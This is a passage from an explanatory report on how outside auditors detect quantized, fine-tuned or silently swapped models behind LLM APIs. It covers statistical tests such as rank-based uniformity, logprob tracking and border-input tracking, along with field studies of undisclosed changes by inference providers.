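An auditor who has the model's weights can also use a local copy to judge how typical each API reply is. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. For each prompt, they request one reply from the API and generate 100 with the local copy.

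They then score all 101 replies with the local copy. At each position in a reply, the copy ranks every possible next token from most to least probable. The reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. A reply that always uses the top-ranked token scores zero, and less probable tokens raise the score.

The next step is to find where the API reply falls among the local ones. If its score is higher than 30 of the 100 local scores and equal to none, its position is 0.30. In general, for prompt *i* with *m* local replies,

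r_i = (1/m) × (number of lower local scores + U_i × number of equal local scores)

where *U_i* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the positions from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API's model chooses improbable tokens too often, the positions bunch up near 1.

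To measure how uneven the positions are, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. They sort the *n* positions from lowest to highest, written r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎, and calculate

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Four evenly spaced positions (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give a test statistic of 0.02. Four positions bunched at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.78. In large samples, a value above about 0.46 is significant at the 5 percent level.

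Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per test, taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. That meant 100 API requests and 10,000 local replies. They assumed that a dishonest host might send only some requests to an altered model, so they measured power as that share rose from zero to all requests and took the average. A test that does no better than chance would score about 0.05 on this scale, because it would still raise false alarms:

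| Alteration | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit weights | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| The same three models, 8-bit weights | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank-based test also did better at detecting fine-tuning on 500 examples and replacement with another model. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights.

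The comparison somewhat favors the rank-based test. Both tests used 100 API requests, but the MMD test spread them over only 10 prompts, and Gao and colleagues had found that it has more power with more prompts. The rank-based test also used the local copy's token rankings, which the MMD test does not.

The rank-based test has an advantage over the MMD test when formatting changes. One host's API left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character by one position. The MMD test flagged that endpoint every time, but only 21 percent of the time after Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

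They also moved unaltered models from one type of graphics processor to another. The rank-based test then raised an alarm in 6 to 9 percent of trials and the MMD test in 8 to 14 percent, compared with an expected rate of about 5 percent for both. Either the new hardware shifted the replies slightly or the tests raise more false alarms than they should.

### Two kinds of reference

An auditor can use the same calculation to check whether an endpoint serves the right model, by comparing its replies with replies generated from trusted weights, or whether the endpoint has changed, by comparing its replies with its earlier ones.

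Comparing an API's replies with those of the published model can give a different result from comparing them with the API's own earlier replies. An inference host that has always served a 4-bit version of an open model will keep failing the first comparison, if the test is sensitive enough, but will pass the second. If the host then switches to the full-precision weights, it will pass the first and fail the second. An auditor checking for undisclosed updates needs the second comparison, because the first can show that a host is serving something other than the published model but not when that began.

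An outsider can make both comparisons for open models. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, does not publish the weights, so an outsider can compare the developer's endpoint only with its own earlier outputs. The rank-based test needs a local copy of the model, so it applies only to open models, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

Access to a closed model resold by another company is a partial exception. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the reseller's endpoint with the developer's official one. They repeatedly ask each to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colors, because models differ in which options they choose most often. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, using five such questions and 250 requests to the reseller, and costs of 5 cents or less per audit for the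 four models they priced.

That comparison assumes that the official endpoint serves the model the developer says it does. If the developer changes the model without telling anyone, an honest reseller will pass on the new version and the two endpoints will still match. Miao and colleagues save money by reusing stored replies from the official endpoint, but after such an update those replies would be out of date and could cause the test to wrongly flag an honest reseller.

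Comparing an endpoint with its own past also limits how the auditor can calculate a p-value. Gao and colleagues could draw thousands of new replies from published weights, but the auditor can't get more replies from last month's version of a closed model once the provider has replaced it. The auditor has to shuffle the stored replies instead, as in the animal example. When Gao and colleagues tested shuffling on two open models, it had about the same power as drawing new replies.

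*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) divides this kind of monitoring into two stages. The auditor first records how the endpoint behaves, then later tests whether it still behaves that way. The paper counts only a difference in the model's weights as a change, but the tests in this section can also detect other changes. To detect either kind, the auditor must save enough of the model's replies before the update, because the auditor can't collect them afterwards.

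## How can small changes be detected cheaply enough for constant monitoring?

An auditor can't know when an update will come, so they have to save replies constantly. Even the basic MMD test, which costs under $1 per run, becomes expensive when an auditor runs it every hour, or 8,760 times a year, on hundreds of endpoints. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to more than 60 providers, listed 813 endpoints when Chauvin and colleagues counted them.

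Chauvin's group has published two methods that cut costs by requesting only one token at a time. Logprob tracking, presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICLR, works on endpoints that return logprobs. Border-input tracking (B3IT), presented later that year at another conference, ICML, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text of the reply.

### Logprob tracking

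The auditor sends the endpoint a single letter, "x", and asks for one token. The provider returns that token and the logprobs of the most probable candidates, between 5 and 20 depending on the provider. The auditor keeps only the logprobs.

Because logprobs fluctuate, the auditor repeats the request several times, averages the logprobs of each token and compares the averages with those from an earlier date. The test statistic is the average gap:

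S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here *a_i* and *b_i* are the average logprobs of token *i* in the earlier and later samples, and *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared in either one. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, the auditor uses the lowest logprob on that list, because the token's true logprob can't be higher.

Suppose the two most probable tokens after "x" are "=" and "y", and the auditor sends four requests on Monday and four on Friday:

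| Token | Monday | Average | Friday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "=" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.55, −0.57, −0.56, −0.56 | −0.56 |
| "y" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.21, −1.21 | −1.20 | −1.10, −1.12, −1.09, −1.09 | −1.10 |

The averages differ by 0.06 for "=" and 0.10 for "y", so S is 0.08. A permutation test gives the p-value, as it does for the MMD. Of the 70 ways to split the eight requests into two groups of four, only the real split and its mirror image give an S of at least 0.08. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so the auditor can report a change at the 5 percent level.

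Eight requests are enough here because each one returns the probabilities directly. In the example, the probability of "=" fell from about 61 to 57 percent. An auditor who could see only the chosen tokens would need about 3,000 replies from each day to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop that small.

The prompt does not have to be related to the update. Fine-tuning and quantization typically affect all of a model's weights, so Chauvin and colleagues expected the effects to show up even in the reply to the prompt "x". Gao and colleagues' results with Wikipedia prompts support this.

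### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure how small a change each method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a program that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Within each type of change, every version doubles the size of the one before:

| Change | Range | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 to 512 training steps | 10 |
| LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning | 1 to 512 training steps | 10 |
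| Pruning (removing) the smallest weights | 1/1,024 of the weights to all of them | 11 |
| Pruning randomly chosen weights | 1/1,024 of the weights to all of them | 11 |
| Adding random noise to every weight | standard deviation of 2⁻¹⁵ to 1 | 16 |

Chauvin and colleagues altered five open models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights, making 290 versions in total. Each training step used one real conversation between a user and GPT-4. Models like these already write in a similar way, so this training changes them only slightly. To imitate a busy service, the researchers mixed their test prompts with other people's conversations in each batch.

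They then compared each original model with itself 1,000 times and with each altered version 1,000 times, using 10 replies per prompt from each side. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gets a higher test statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

They ran two other methods on the same models. The MMD test used 25 prompts and replies of 50 tokens, and a benchmark test compared accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

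| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Tokens per comparison | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 48 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark test | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | about 220,000 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | about 49,000 | $146 |

Logprob tracking did much better than the MMD test. Its lead over the benchmark test is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap, but logprob tracking costs less than 1/2,000 as much as the benchmark test.

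The methods also differ greatly on the smallest changes, which the average doesn't show. For pruning, the MMD test reliably reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half the weights were removed, while the benchmark test needed a sixteenth removed and logprob tracking needed a thousandth or less. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of full fine-tuning. The choice of prompt made little difference to logprob tracking. Among 16 prompts, the longest, at about 33 tokens, gave an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the letter "x".

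The yearly costs assume prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, with one reply per prompt each hour. A comparison in TinyChange used 10 replies from each side, so at this rate an auditor would need 10 hours to collect a new sample. Collecting 10 new replies every hour would raise the cost tenfold, to about $1.40 a year. The costs of the other two methods would also rise tenfold, so the ranking would stay the same.

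TinyChange leaves out some of the changes that matter most to customers. None of its 58 versions is quantized or has a new system prompt, although noise and pruning may have effects similar to quantization. The simulated traffic also reproduced only the non-determinism caused by batching. On a live service, hardware differences could add more non-determinism and hide small changes.

### Why LoRA is harder to detect

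All three methods struggled with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, but with LoRA the developer freezes the original weights, trains a pair of much smaller matrices, and adds their product to the originals.

Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of training moved the weights of their smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

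| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

It took 256 steps of LoRA to move the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning.

Their explanation starts from the fact that any change to a matrix of weights is a sum of simpler changes in separate directions, with sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The size of the whole change is the square root of the sum of all the σ². The two small LoRA matrices can produce changes in only a few directions at once, a limit called the rank, which was 8 in TinyChange. If LoRA reproduces the full change as well as it can with *k* directions, the size of its change is

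√(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_k²)

which can't exceed the size of the full change and is usually much smaller.

This probably explains only part of the gap. It depends on LoRA closely approximating full fine-tuning, and it doesn't explain why the ratio falls from 3,000 to 250 as training continues. TinyChange also applied LoRA only to the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate each token to the others, while full fine-tuning changed the rest of the model too.

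These updates therefore seem hard to detect because they are small, rather than because they use LoRA. TinyChange used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for both kinds of fine-tuning. A developer who trained LoRA at a higher rate, or for longer, would move the weights further and make the update easier to detect.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Without logprobs, an auditor sees only which token the model outputs. For most prompts at low temperature, a small update doesn't change that token. If one token's raw score is well ahead of the rest, the model will output it both before and after the update.

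B3IT uses prompts, called border inputs, for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. An unchanged model sometimes answers such a prompt with one token and sometimes with another. A small update is likely to move the tied scores by different amounts and break the tie, and at low temperature the model will then almost always choose the same token.

The temperature formula shows how strong the effect is. Suppose two tokens tie at 50 percent each, and an update raises one raw score by 0.01:

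| Temperature | Probability of the higher-scoring token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% |

An 80 percent chance of detecting this change would require more than 600,000 replies from each side of the comparison at a temperature of 1, but only a handful at 0.001.

### The phase-transition theorem

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* turns this idea into a theorem about the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the effect of an update on the token probabilities with the randomness of the draw. For a given direction of change in the weights, let *v_i* be the rate at which the raw score of token *i* moves. The paper's matrix formula then reduces to

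SNR² = Var(v) / T²

where *T* is the temperature and Var(v) is the variance of *v_i* when the model draws token *i* with its usual probability at that temperature.

Let *k* be the number of tokens that share the highest raw score. The theorem states:

- If k = 1, then SNR² → 0 as T → 0.
- If k ≥ 2, then SNR² → ∞ as T → 0, for almost every direction of change.

The exceptions are changes that move all the tied scores by the same amount and so leave the tie intact.

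If two tokens tie for most likely, each keeps a probability of one half however low the temperature *T* is. The variance stays at (v₁ − v₂)²/4, so SNR² is (v₁ − v₂)²/(4T²) and grows without limit as *T* falls. If one token leads, the probability of every other token shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the gap between its logit and the leader's. The variance then shrinks much faster than T², so SNR² falls toward zero.

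For example, when two tokens have v₁ − v₂ = 1 and the temperature is 1, SNR² is 0.25 if they tie and 0.20 if one leads by 1, so a tie offers little advantage. At a temperature of 0.1, SNR² is 25 if they tie and 0.005 if one leads by 1.

The ratio also determines how many replies an auditor needs. If an update of size ε is small and the auditor collects a large number *n* of replies, the best possible test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate misses the update with probability

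Φ(1.64 − ε √n × SNR)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Halving the temperature on a tied prompt doubles the SNR, so the auditor can get the same power from a quarter as many replies.

The researchers found many prompts that behaved as if they produced exact ties, although in theory such ties should almost never occur, because raw scores can take any value. They attribute these apparent ties to non-determinism and to rounding, since computers store the scores with limited precision.

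Live services don't fully match the theory. As the temperature approaches zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input should approach the number needed at exactly zero, but on 93 live endpoints it settled toward a different value. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin calls this an open puzzle and doubts that special handling of a zero temperature can fully explain it. The theorem gives a reason to look for ties, but the evidence that the method works is experimental.

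### Finding a tie and watching it

To find border inputs, the auditor sends thousands of one-token prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and keeps any that produce more than one answer. The search misses some, because a prompt evenly split between two answers gives the same answer all three times a quarter of the time. Repeating each prompt more often would find more border inputs but use more requests on ordinary prompts. If 1 prompt in 100 is a border input, finding one takes about 399 requests on average with three tries per prompt, and 456 with four.

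Among 20,000 short prompts, the researchers found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs for each of nine open models. On most of the commercial endpoints they tried, they needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find at least one border input.

A border input for one model is rarely useful for another. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another were 2.4 times higher when both served the same model, but only 1.07 times higher when the models differed. An auditor therefore has to search each endpoint separately.

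The auditor next records 50 replies to each border input as a reference. At each later check, the auditor requests a few more and compares them. The simplest rule is to report a change if any token appears in one sample but not the other. For a tie among *k* equally likely tokens, with *n₁* reference replies and *n₂* new ones, the false-alarm rate is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With a two-way tie and 50 reference replies, the first term is 2 × (1/2)⁵⁰, or about 2 in a quadrillion. The second term depends on the number of new replies:

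| New replies | Second term | False-alarm bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 × (1/2)³ | 25% |
| 10 | 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ | 0.2% |

Even if nothing has changed, three new replies will all be the same a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses will. The test almost always catches a tie that has broken completely. It would miss one only if all 50 reference replies happened to be the same token, which has a probability of at most (1/2)⁵⁰.

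An auditor could lower the false-alarm rate by requesting 10 replies to one prompt, but spreading the requests over several prompts works better at the same cost. In the researchers' tests, 5 prompts with 10 replies each outperformed 1 prompt with 50. They settled on 5 prompts with 3 replies each.

The false alarm rate depends on how the results from different prompts are combined. In the paper's pseudocode, a mismatch on any one prompt counts as a change. With five evenly tied prompts and three replies to each, that rule would raise a false alarm in 76 percent of checks. In their experiments, the researchers instead averaged the total variation distance across prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two samples' token shares. If the reference replies are split evenly, three identical new replies give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17.

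Five broken ties would bring the average to 0.5. Five unbroken ties could reach 0.5 without any new tokens appearing only if each of the five prompts gave three identical replies, which has a probability of (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. At one check an hour, that would still mean about nine false alarms a year.

Averaging also helps when a tie is uneven. If a model chooses one token 80 percent of the time, three new replies will be identical in 52 percent of checks, compared with the 25 percent bound for an even tie. But three copies of the more common token produce a distance of only 0.2.

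### Accuracy and cost without logprobs

The researchers tested B3IT on a larger version of TinyChange, with nine models of up to 9 billion weights, longer fine-tuning runs of up to 4,096 steps, and much smaller amounts of pruning and noise. B3IT reached an AUC of about 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Its AUC was 0.87 on the smallest fine-tuning change, a single step.

None of the earlier text-only methods reached 0.9. The MMD test, run at temperature zero, scored 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. These figures can't be compared directly with those from the first version of TinyChange, because the models and changes differ. The benchmark test did much better than the MMD test in the first study, but the MMD test came closest to B3IT in the second. The ranking of the older methods evidently depends on the set of changes and the settings.

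B3IT's $2.20 pays for 15 requests an hour, which is a complete check, while logprob tracking's $0.14 pays for one. With 10 new replies an hour, logprob tracking would cost about $1.40, so the two methods are closer in cost than they first appear. On the live endpoints that the researchers monitored, which charged less on average, hourly B3IT checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. The initial search and reference replies added less than half a cent.

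### Where the methods can be used

Of the 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, 710 answered a test request, and 164 of those (23 percent) returned logprobs. These included every available xAI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open models. OpenAI restricts logprobs on many of its newer reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models", but did get some from GPT-5.1.

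A provider can also block one-token requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for requests to GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At the prices used above, logprob tracking would still be cheap, with its yearly cost rising from $0.14 to about $1.70.

B3IT can cover more endpoints. The researchers searched 131 endpoints, serving 78 models, and found at least one border input on 73 percent of them after 1,000 prompts and on 76 percent after 2,000. The figure rose to 78 percent when they included reasoning models that had to write some of their working first. Their standard setup uses five border inputs, and they found that many on only 69 percent of endpoints.

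The researchers sampled only endpoints that charged an average of $0.50 or less per million tokens, which excludes many of the most capable models. Whether border inputs can be found also seems to depend on how a provider runs the model. The researchers found none on DeepSeek's own endpoint for V3.2 but found dozens for the same model on several inference hosts.

Some recent models don't let customers lower the temperature, which removes most of the advantage of a tie. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings. Braintrust, a company whose software stores developers' prompts, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later models accept a temperature setting only with reasoning turned off. Some earlier models are stricter. A user in another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, tried to set "gpt-5-nano" to 0.1 and got an error message that only the default of 1 is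 supported.

Hidden reasoning causes a separate problem, because a reasoning model's first token is part of its reasoning and may not be returned. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could, and otherwise read the first token of the reasoning if the provider returned it. Neither approach worked for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock, which reasoned without returning the text.

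Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a similar arrangement, in which a response can begin with reasoning blocks whose text is empty by default. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says customers can turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5, but only at effort settings of "high" or below. An auditor who turns it off can read the first token again, but is then monitoring the model without the reasoning that many customers use.

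The accuracy figures for both methods come from models with at most 9 billion weights, because measuring accuracy requires altering a model in a known way. Chauvin's group has run both methods on much larger models behind live endpoints and flagged several dozen apparent changes. Those runs can't show how many changes the methods missed, since only the providers know when they altered their models.

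## What has monitoring of live services found?

Most of the evidence about changes to live services comes from three field studies. Chauvin's group ran logprob tracking in 2025 and B3IT in early 2026, both times comparing each endpoint with its own earlier behavior. In 2024, Gao's group compared endpoints with the weights Meta had published for its Llama models.

### Four months of logprob tracking

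Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at 10 providers. The project ran for more than four months, but they monitored each endpoint for only about 12 weeks on average, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years (an endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for one year).

That amounts to about 375,000 hourly comparisons. At the usual 5 percent level, they would have had almost 19,000 false alarms even if no provider had changed anything. They used a much stricter rule:

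1. Each hour, compare two adjacent sets of 24 hourly samples and calculate S, the average gap between the tokens' logprobs.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of S over a window of 100 hours.
3. Report a change if S is at least 12 standard deviations above that mean and also greater than 1.0.

The requirement of 12 standard deviations prevents alarms on endpoints whose logprobs always fluctuate widely. The fixed limit of 1.0 excludes small shifts. It is a high limit, because the probabilities of the listed tokens must rise or fall by a factor of about 2.7 on average to reach it. When "=" fell from 61 to 57 percent in the earlier worked example, S was only 0.08. The field study therefore probably missed many updates as small as those the method detected in TinyChange.

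Under this rule, the researchers flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint-year:

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
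| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The counts are too small to rank most of these companies. If changes occur independently and at random times, nine changes at Fireworks are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 4 a year. The zero for DeepSeek comes from one endpoint watched for about five weeks, so it is almost no evidence of how often DeepSeek makes changes.

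The lack of alarms on OpenAI's endpoints is more informative. If each endpoint had changed at the overall rate of 0.86 times a year, there would have been about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3 in 1,000. But OpenAI could still have made a large change to each endpoint about every two years, because at that rate there would be a roughly 5 percent chance of no alarms in this much data.

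One of the OpenAI endpoints served the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which Liu later accused OpenAI of silently updating. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in it between June and December 2025. This doesn't refute Liu's claim, which concerns May and June 2026.

The changes were concentrated on a few endpoints. Of the 189 endpoints, 160 had no alarms, while DeepSeek V3-0324 at Fireworks and Hermes 4 405B at Nebius had three each. The changes also varied in kind. After the change to DeepSeek R1 at Crusoe, a different token became the most probable reply to "x". For one model at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. The researchers think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

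Two of the changes appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model. This makes them more likely to be real, though the total of 37 may count some events twice.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The five inference hosts with alarms also account for 34, so the other three were apparently one change to xAI's Grok 4 and two on Azure, including one to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The names "grok-4" and "gpt-4o" don't include a date, so these alarms could have come from a provider pointing the name to a different version of the model.

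The proportion of 34 in 37 partly reflects which endpoints the researchers monitored, since OpenAI, xAI and Azure accounted for only about a quarter of the data. Still, those three companies had about 0.3 changes per endpoint-year, compared with 1.1 at the other seven. Chauvin and colleagues conclude that undisclosed changes are "pervasive regardless of whether the model itself is open". Their data support this for inference hosts, but only weakly for closed models.

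### Twenty-three days of border inputs

The B3IT study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, drew its endpoints from OpenRouter. The researchers excluded free endpoints, which they considered unreliable, and those that charged more than $30 in total for a million input tokens and a million output tokens. They also excluded endpoints that used more than 10 input tokens for a single letter or returned more than one output token. They chose 93 of the remaining 373, including at least one from each of 38 providers. They found the five border inputs they needed on 54 of these, although the appendix lists only 53.

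They checked these endpoints once a day for 23 days, using the same settings as in the TinyChange tests. They counted a change only if the average distance from the reference replies stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. This rule excludes brief disturbances, such as a faulty server that a provider repairs the next day, and any change in the first or last four days of the study.

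Eight endpoints met the rule, which works out to about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The two studies watched different endpoints and set different thresholds, so the difference doesn't show that providers had begun changing models more often. Eight changes in so short a time are also consistent with a true rate as low as 1 per endpoint-year.

One of the eight matches a public record. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" to "Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512", a newer model about twice the size, and recorded the switch in its changelog. The entry gives both models and the date, making it the best corroboration in either study.

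The researchers offer a weaker explanation for two more alarms, which involved DeepSeek V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI redirected that model to DeepSeek V3.1 on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that other hosts may have done the same. But the changelog entry covers only Together AI's service. The researchers also monitored DeepSeek V3-0324 at Fireworks and Baseten and reported no change at either.

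### Llama endpoints and Meta's weights

Gao and colleagues collected replies from 31 endpoints at nine providers in July and August 2024. The endpoints served four versions of Llama. The researchers used the Wikipedia prompts for all four and added coding problems and general instructions for the two smaller ones. For each set of prompts, they ran the MMD test ten times at the 1 percent level, and they flagged an endpoint if at least half of the runs found a difference. These were the results by provider:

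| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed from Meta's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

At this level, the researchers should have expected fewer than one false alarm, so chance can't explain 11 flagged endpoints. Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's version also gave less varied replies than Meta's weights did. In three sample continuations of a passage about a book of interviews, it gave St. Martin's Press as the publisher and 1988 as the year every time, while three continuations from Meta's weights were all different.

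Different replies are not necessarily worse. The MMD between two endpoints was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy on the coding problems (R² = 0.39, where 1 is a perfect relationship).

Of the nine providers, only Together AI and Fireworks had disclosed optimizations that could alter a model's replies. Together AI had disclosed quantization, and Fireworks had disclosed semantic caching, which reuses a stored reply when a similar request arrives. The other seven providers accounted for ten of the 11 flagged endpoints. Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed quantization, so a pass doesn't show that a host serves the full-precision model. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper declares this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

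This audit is evidence of undisclosed alterations, but not of updates, because it doesn't show when the alterations began. It could also have missed an update, because rate limits forced the researchers to collect some samples over several weeks. They gathered Groq's replies for Llama-3.1 70B, one of the flagged endpoints, on various days between 2 and 24 August. If Groq had updated the model in that period, the sample would have mixed replies from both versions.

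### What providers have confirmed

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about the suspected changes the team had seen by then. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. That makes it more plausible that the alarms for Nebius reflected real changes, but it doesn't confirm any particular one.

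The claim that the changes were undisclosed therefore rests mostly on the lack of any known notice. That is good evidence only if someone has looked for notices, and the logprob study describes no check of its 37 dates against the providers' changelogs or emails to customers. Some of the 37 changes may have been announced without the researchers knowing.

In a blog post about both studies, Chauvin writes that his group found several undisclosed changes with B3IT, then adds that "one of them was disclosed". That one was Together AI's redirection of the Mistral model, which he says the company did "silently (though with a public announcement)". A customer who didn't read the changelog would have had no warning, but the update counts as disclosed under the definition used here because the notice named the model and gave a date.

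The notice did not make clear how much the model had changed. Together AI lists the new model as an upgrade of the "same lineage", while Chauvin calls it "entirely different". Together AI's rules forbid it to redirect customers automatically when the new model behaves very differently, when the price rises by more than 10 percent, or when a change in safety policy noticeably affects the replies. In those cases it keeps both models available for two weeks, and customers have to switch themselves. B3IT's alarm can't show whether Together AI followed these rules, because even a very small change can break a tie between two tokens.

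Results like these are hard to confirm in general. Outsiders can most easily confirm a change by finding the provider's announcement, but an undisclosed change has none, so confirmation usually depends on the provider admitting the change later.

Anthropic has admitted that bugs in its infrastructure made Claude's replies worse in 2025. At the peak, they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, the problem went undetected for weeks. Neither the logprob study nor the B3IT monitoring could have caught it, because the first included no Anthropic endpoints and the second had not yet begun.

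### The gap in coverage

Logprob tracking works only where a provider returns logprobs, so the 2025 study could track only endpoints that do. It included endpoints from OpenAI and xAI but none from Anthropic or Google. Inference hosts, which mostly serve open-weight models, supplied nearly three-quarters of the data.

B3IT reached further. According to the appendix of *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, the endpoints with border inputs included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The limit of $30 excluded only the most expensive models. (The much lower limit of $0.50 applied to a separate study of how common border inputs are, which involved no monitoring over time.)

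However, watching two Anthropic endpoints for 23 days gives only 46 endpoint-days. At the average rate from the logprob study, the expected number of changes in that time is about 0.1, so even if neither endpoint changed, that would be very weak evidence about how often Anthropic updates its models.

The monitoring included several of Google's open-weight Gemma models, served by inference hosts, but none of its Gemini models. The researchers tried two Gemini models, each through two Google services, and found no border inputs after about 15,000 requests to each endpoint. They found some for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash in the separate study, so the method can work on at least some Gemini models. Results also differed between services for the same model, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had border inputs on Anthropic's API but the researchers found none on Amazon Bedrock.

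The monitoring also missed some reasoning models, whose first token is often hidden. Of the 93 endpoints, 18 returned only empty replies, and 16 of those served reasoning models.

Later projects have not clearly filled these gaps. Chauvin writes that his group still monitors "a good number of APIs" and is building a website to publish live results, which could provide a longer record. GardenBench's daily scores are only weak evidence of updates, and Wiese did not match the decline in one service to a version or a notice. For closed frontier models, the longest record made with a tested method for detecting changes is still the 6.9 endpoint-years from older OpenAI models that return logprobs. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, does not return them, so nobody outside the company can monitor it with the same method.

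## Can an outsider tell which model is being served?

The monitoring methods described so far can show that an endpoint has changed, but they don't identify the new model. When Together AI redirected its Mistral endpoint, B3IT detected the change, but the researchers learned what the new model was only from the company's changelog. Fingerprinting is meant to identify a model or its family from a pattern in its responses, called a fingerprint.

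### How a fingerprint works

A fingerprinting method needs a set of questions, a library of replies from known models, and a way to measure which known model the new replies most resemble. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented one such method, LLMmap, in 2025, and later studies often use it as a baseline. LLMmap sends eight questions that different models tend to answer differently. Some ask about general knowledge, some touch on a model's safety training, and some mix languages.

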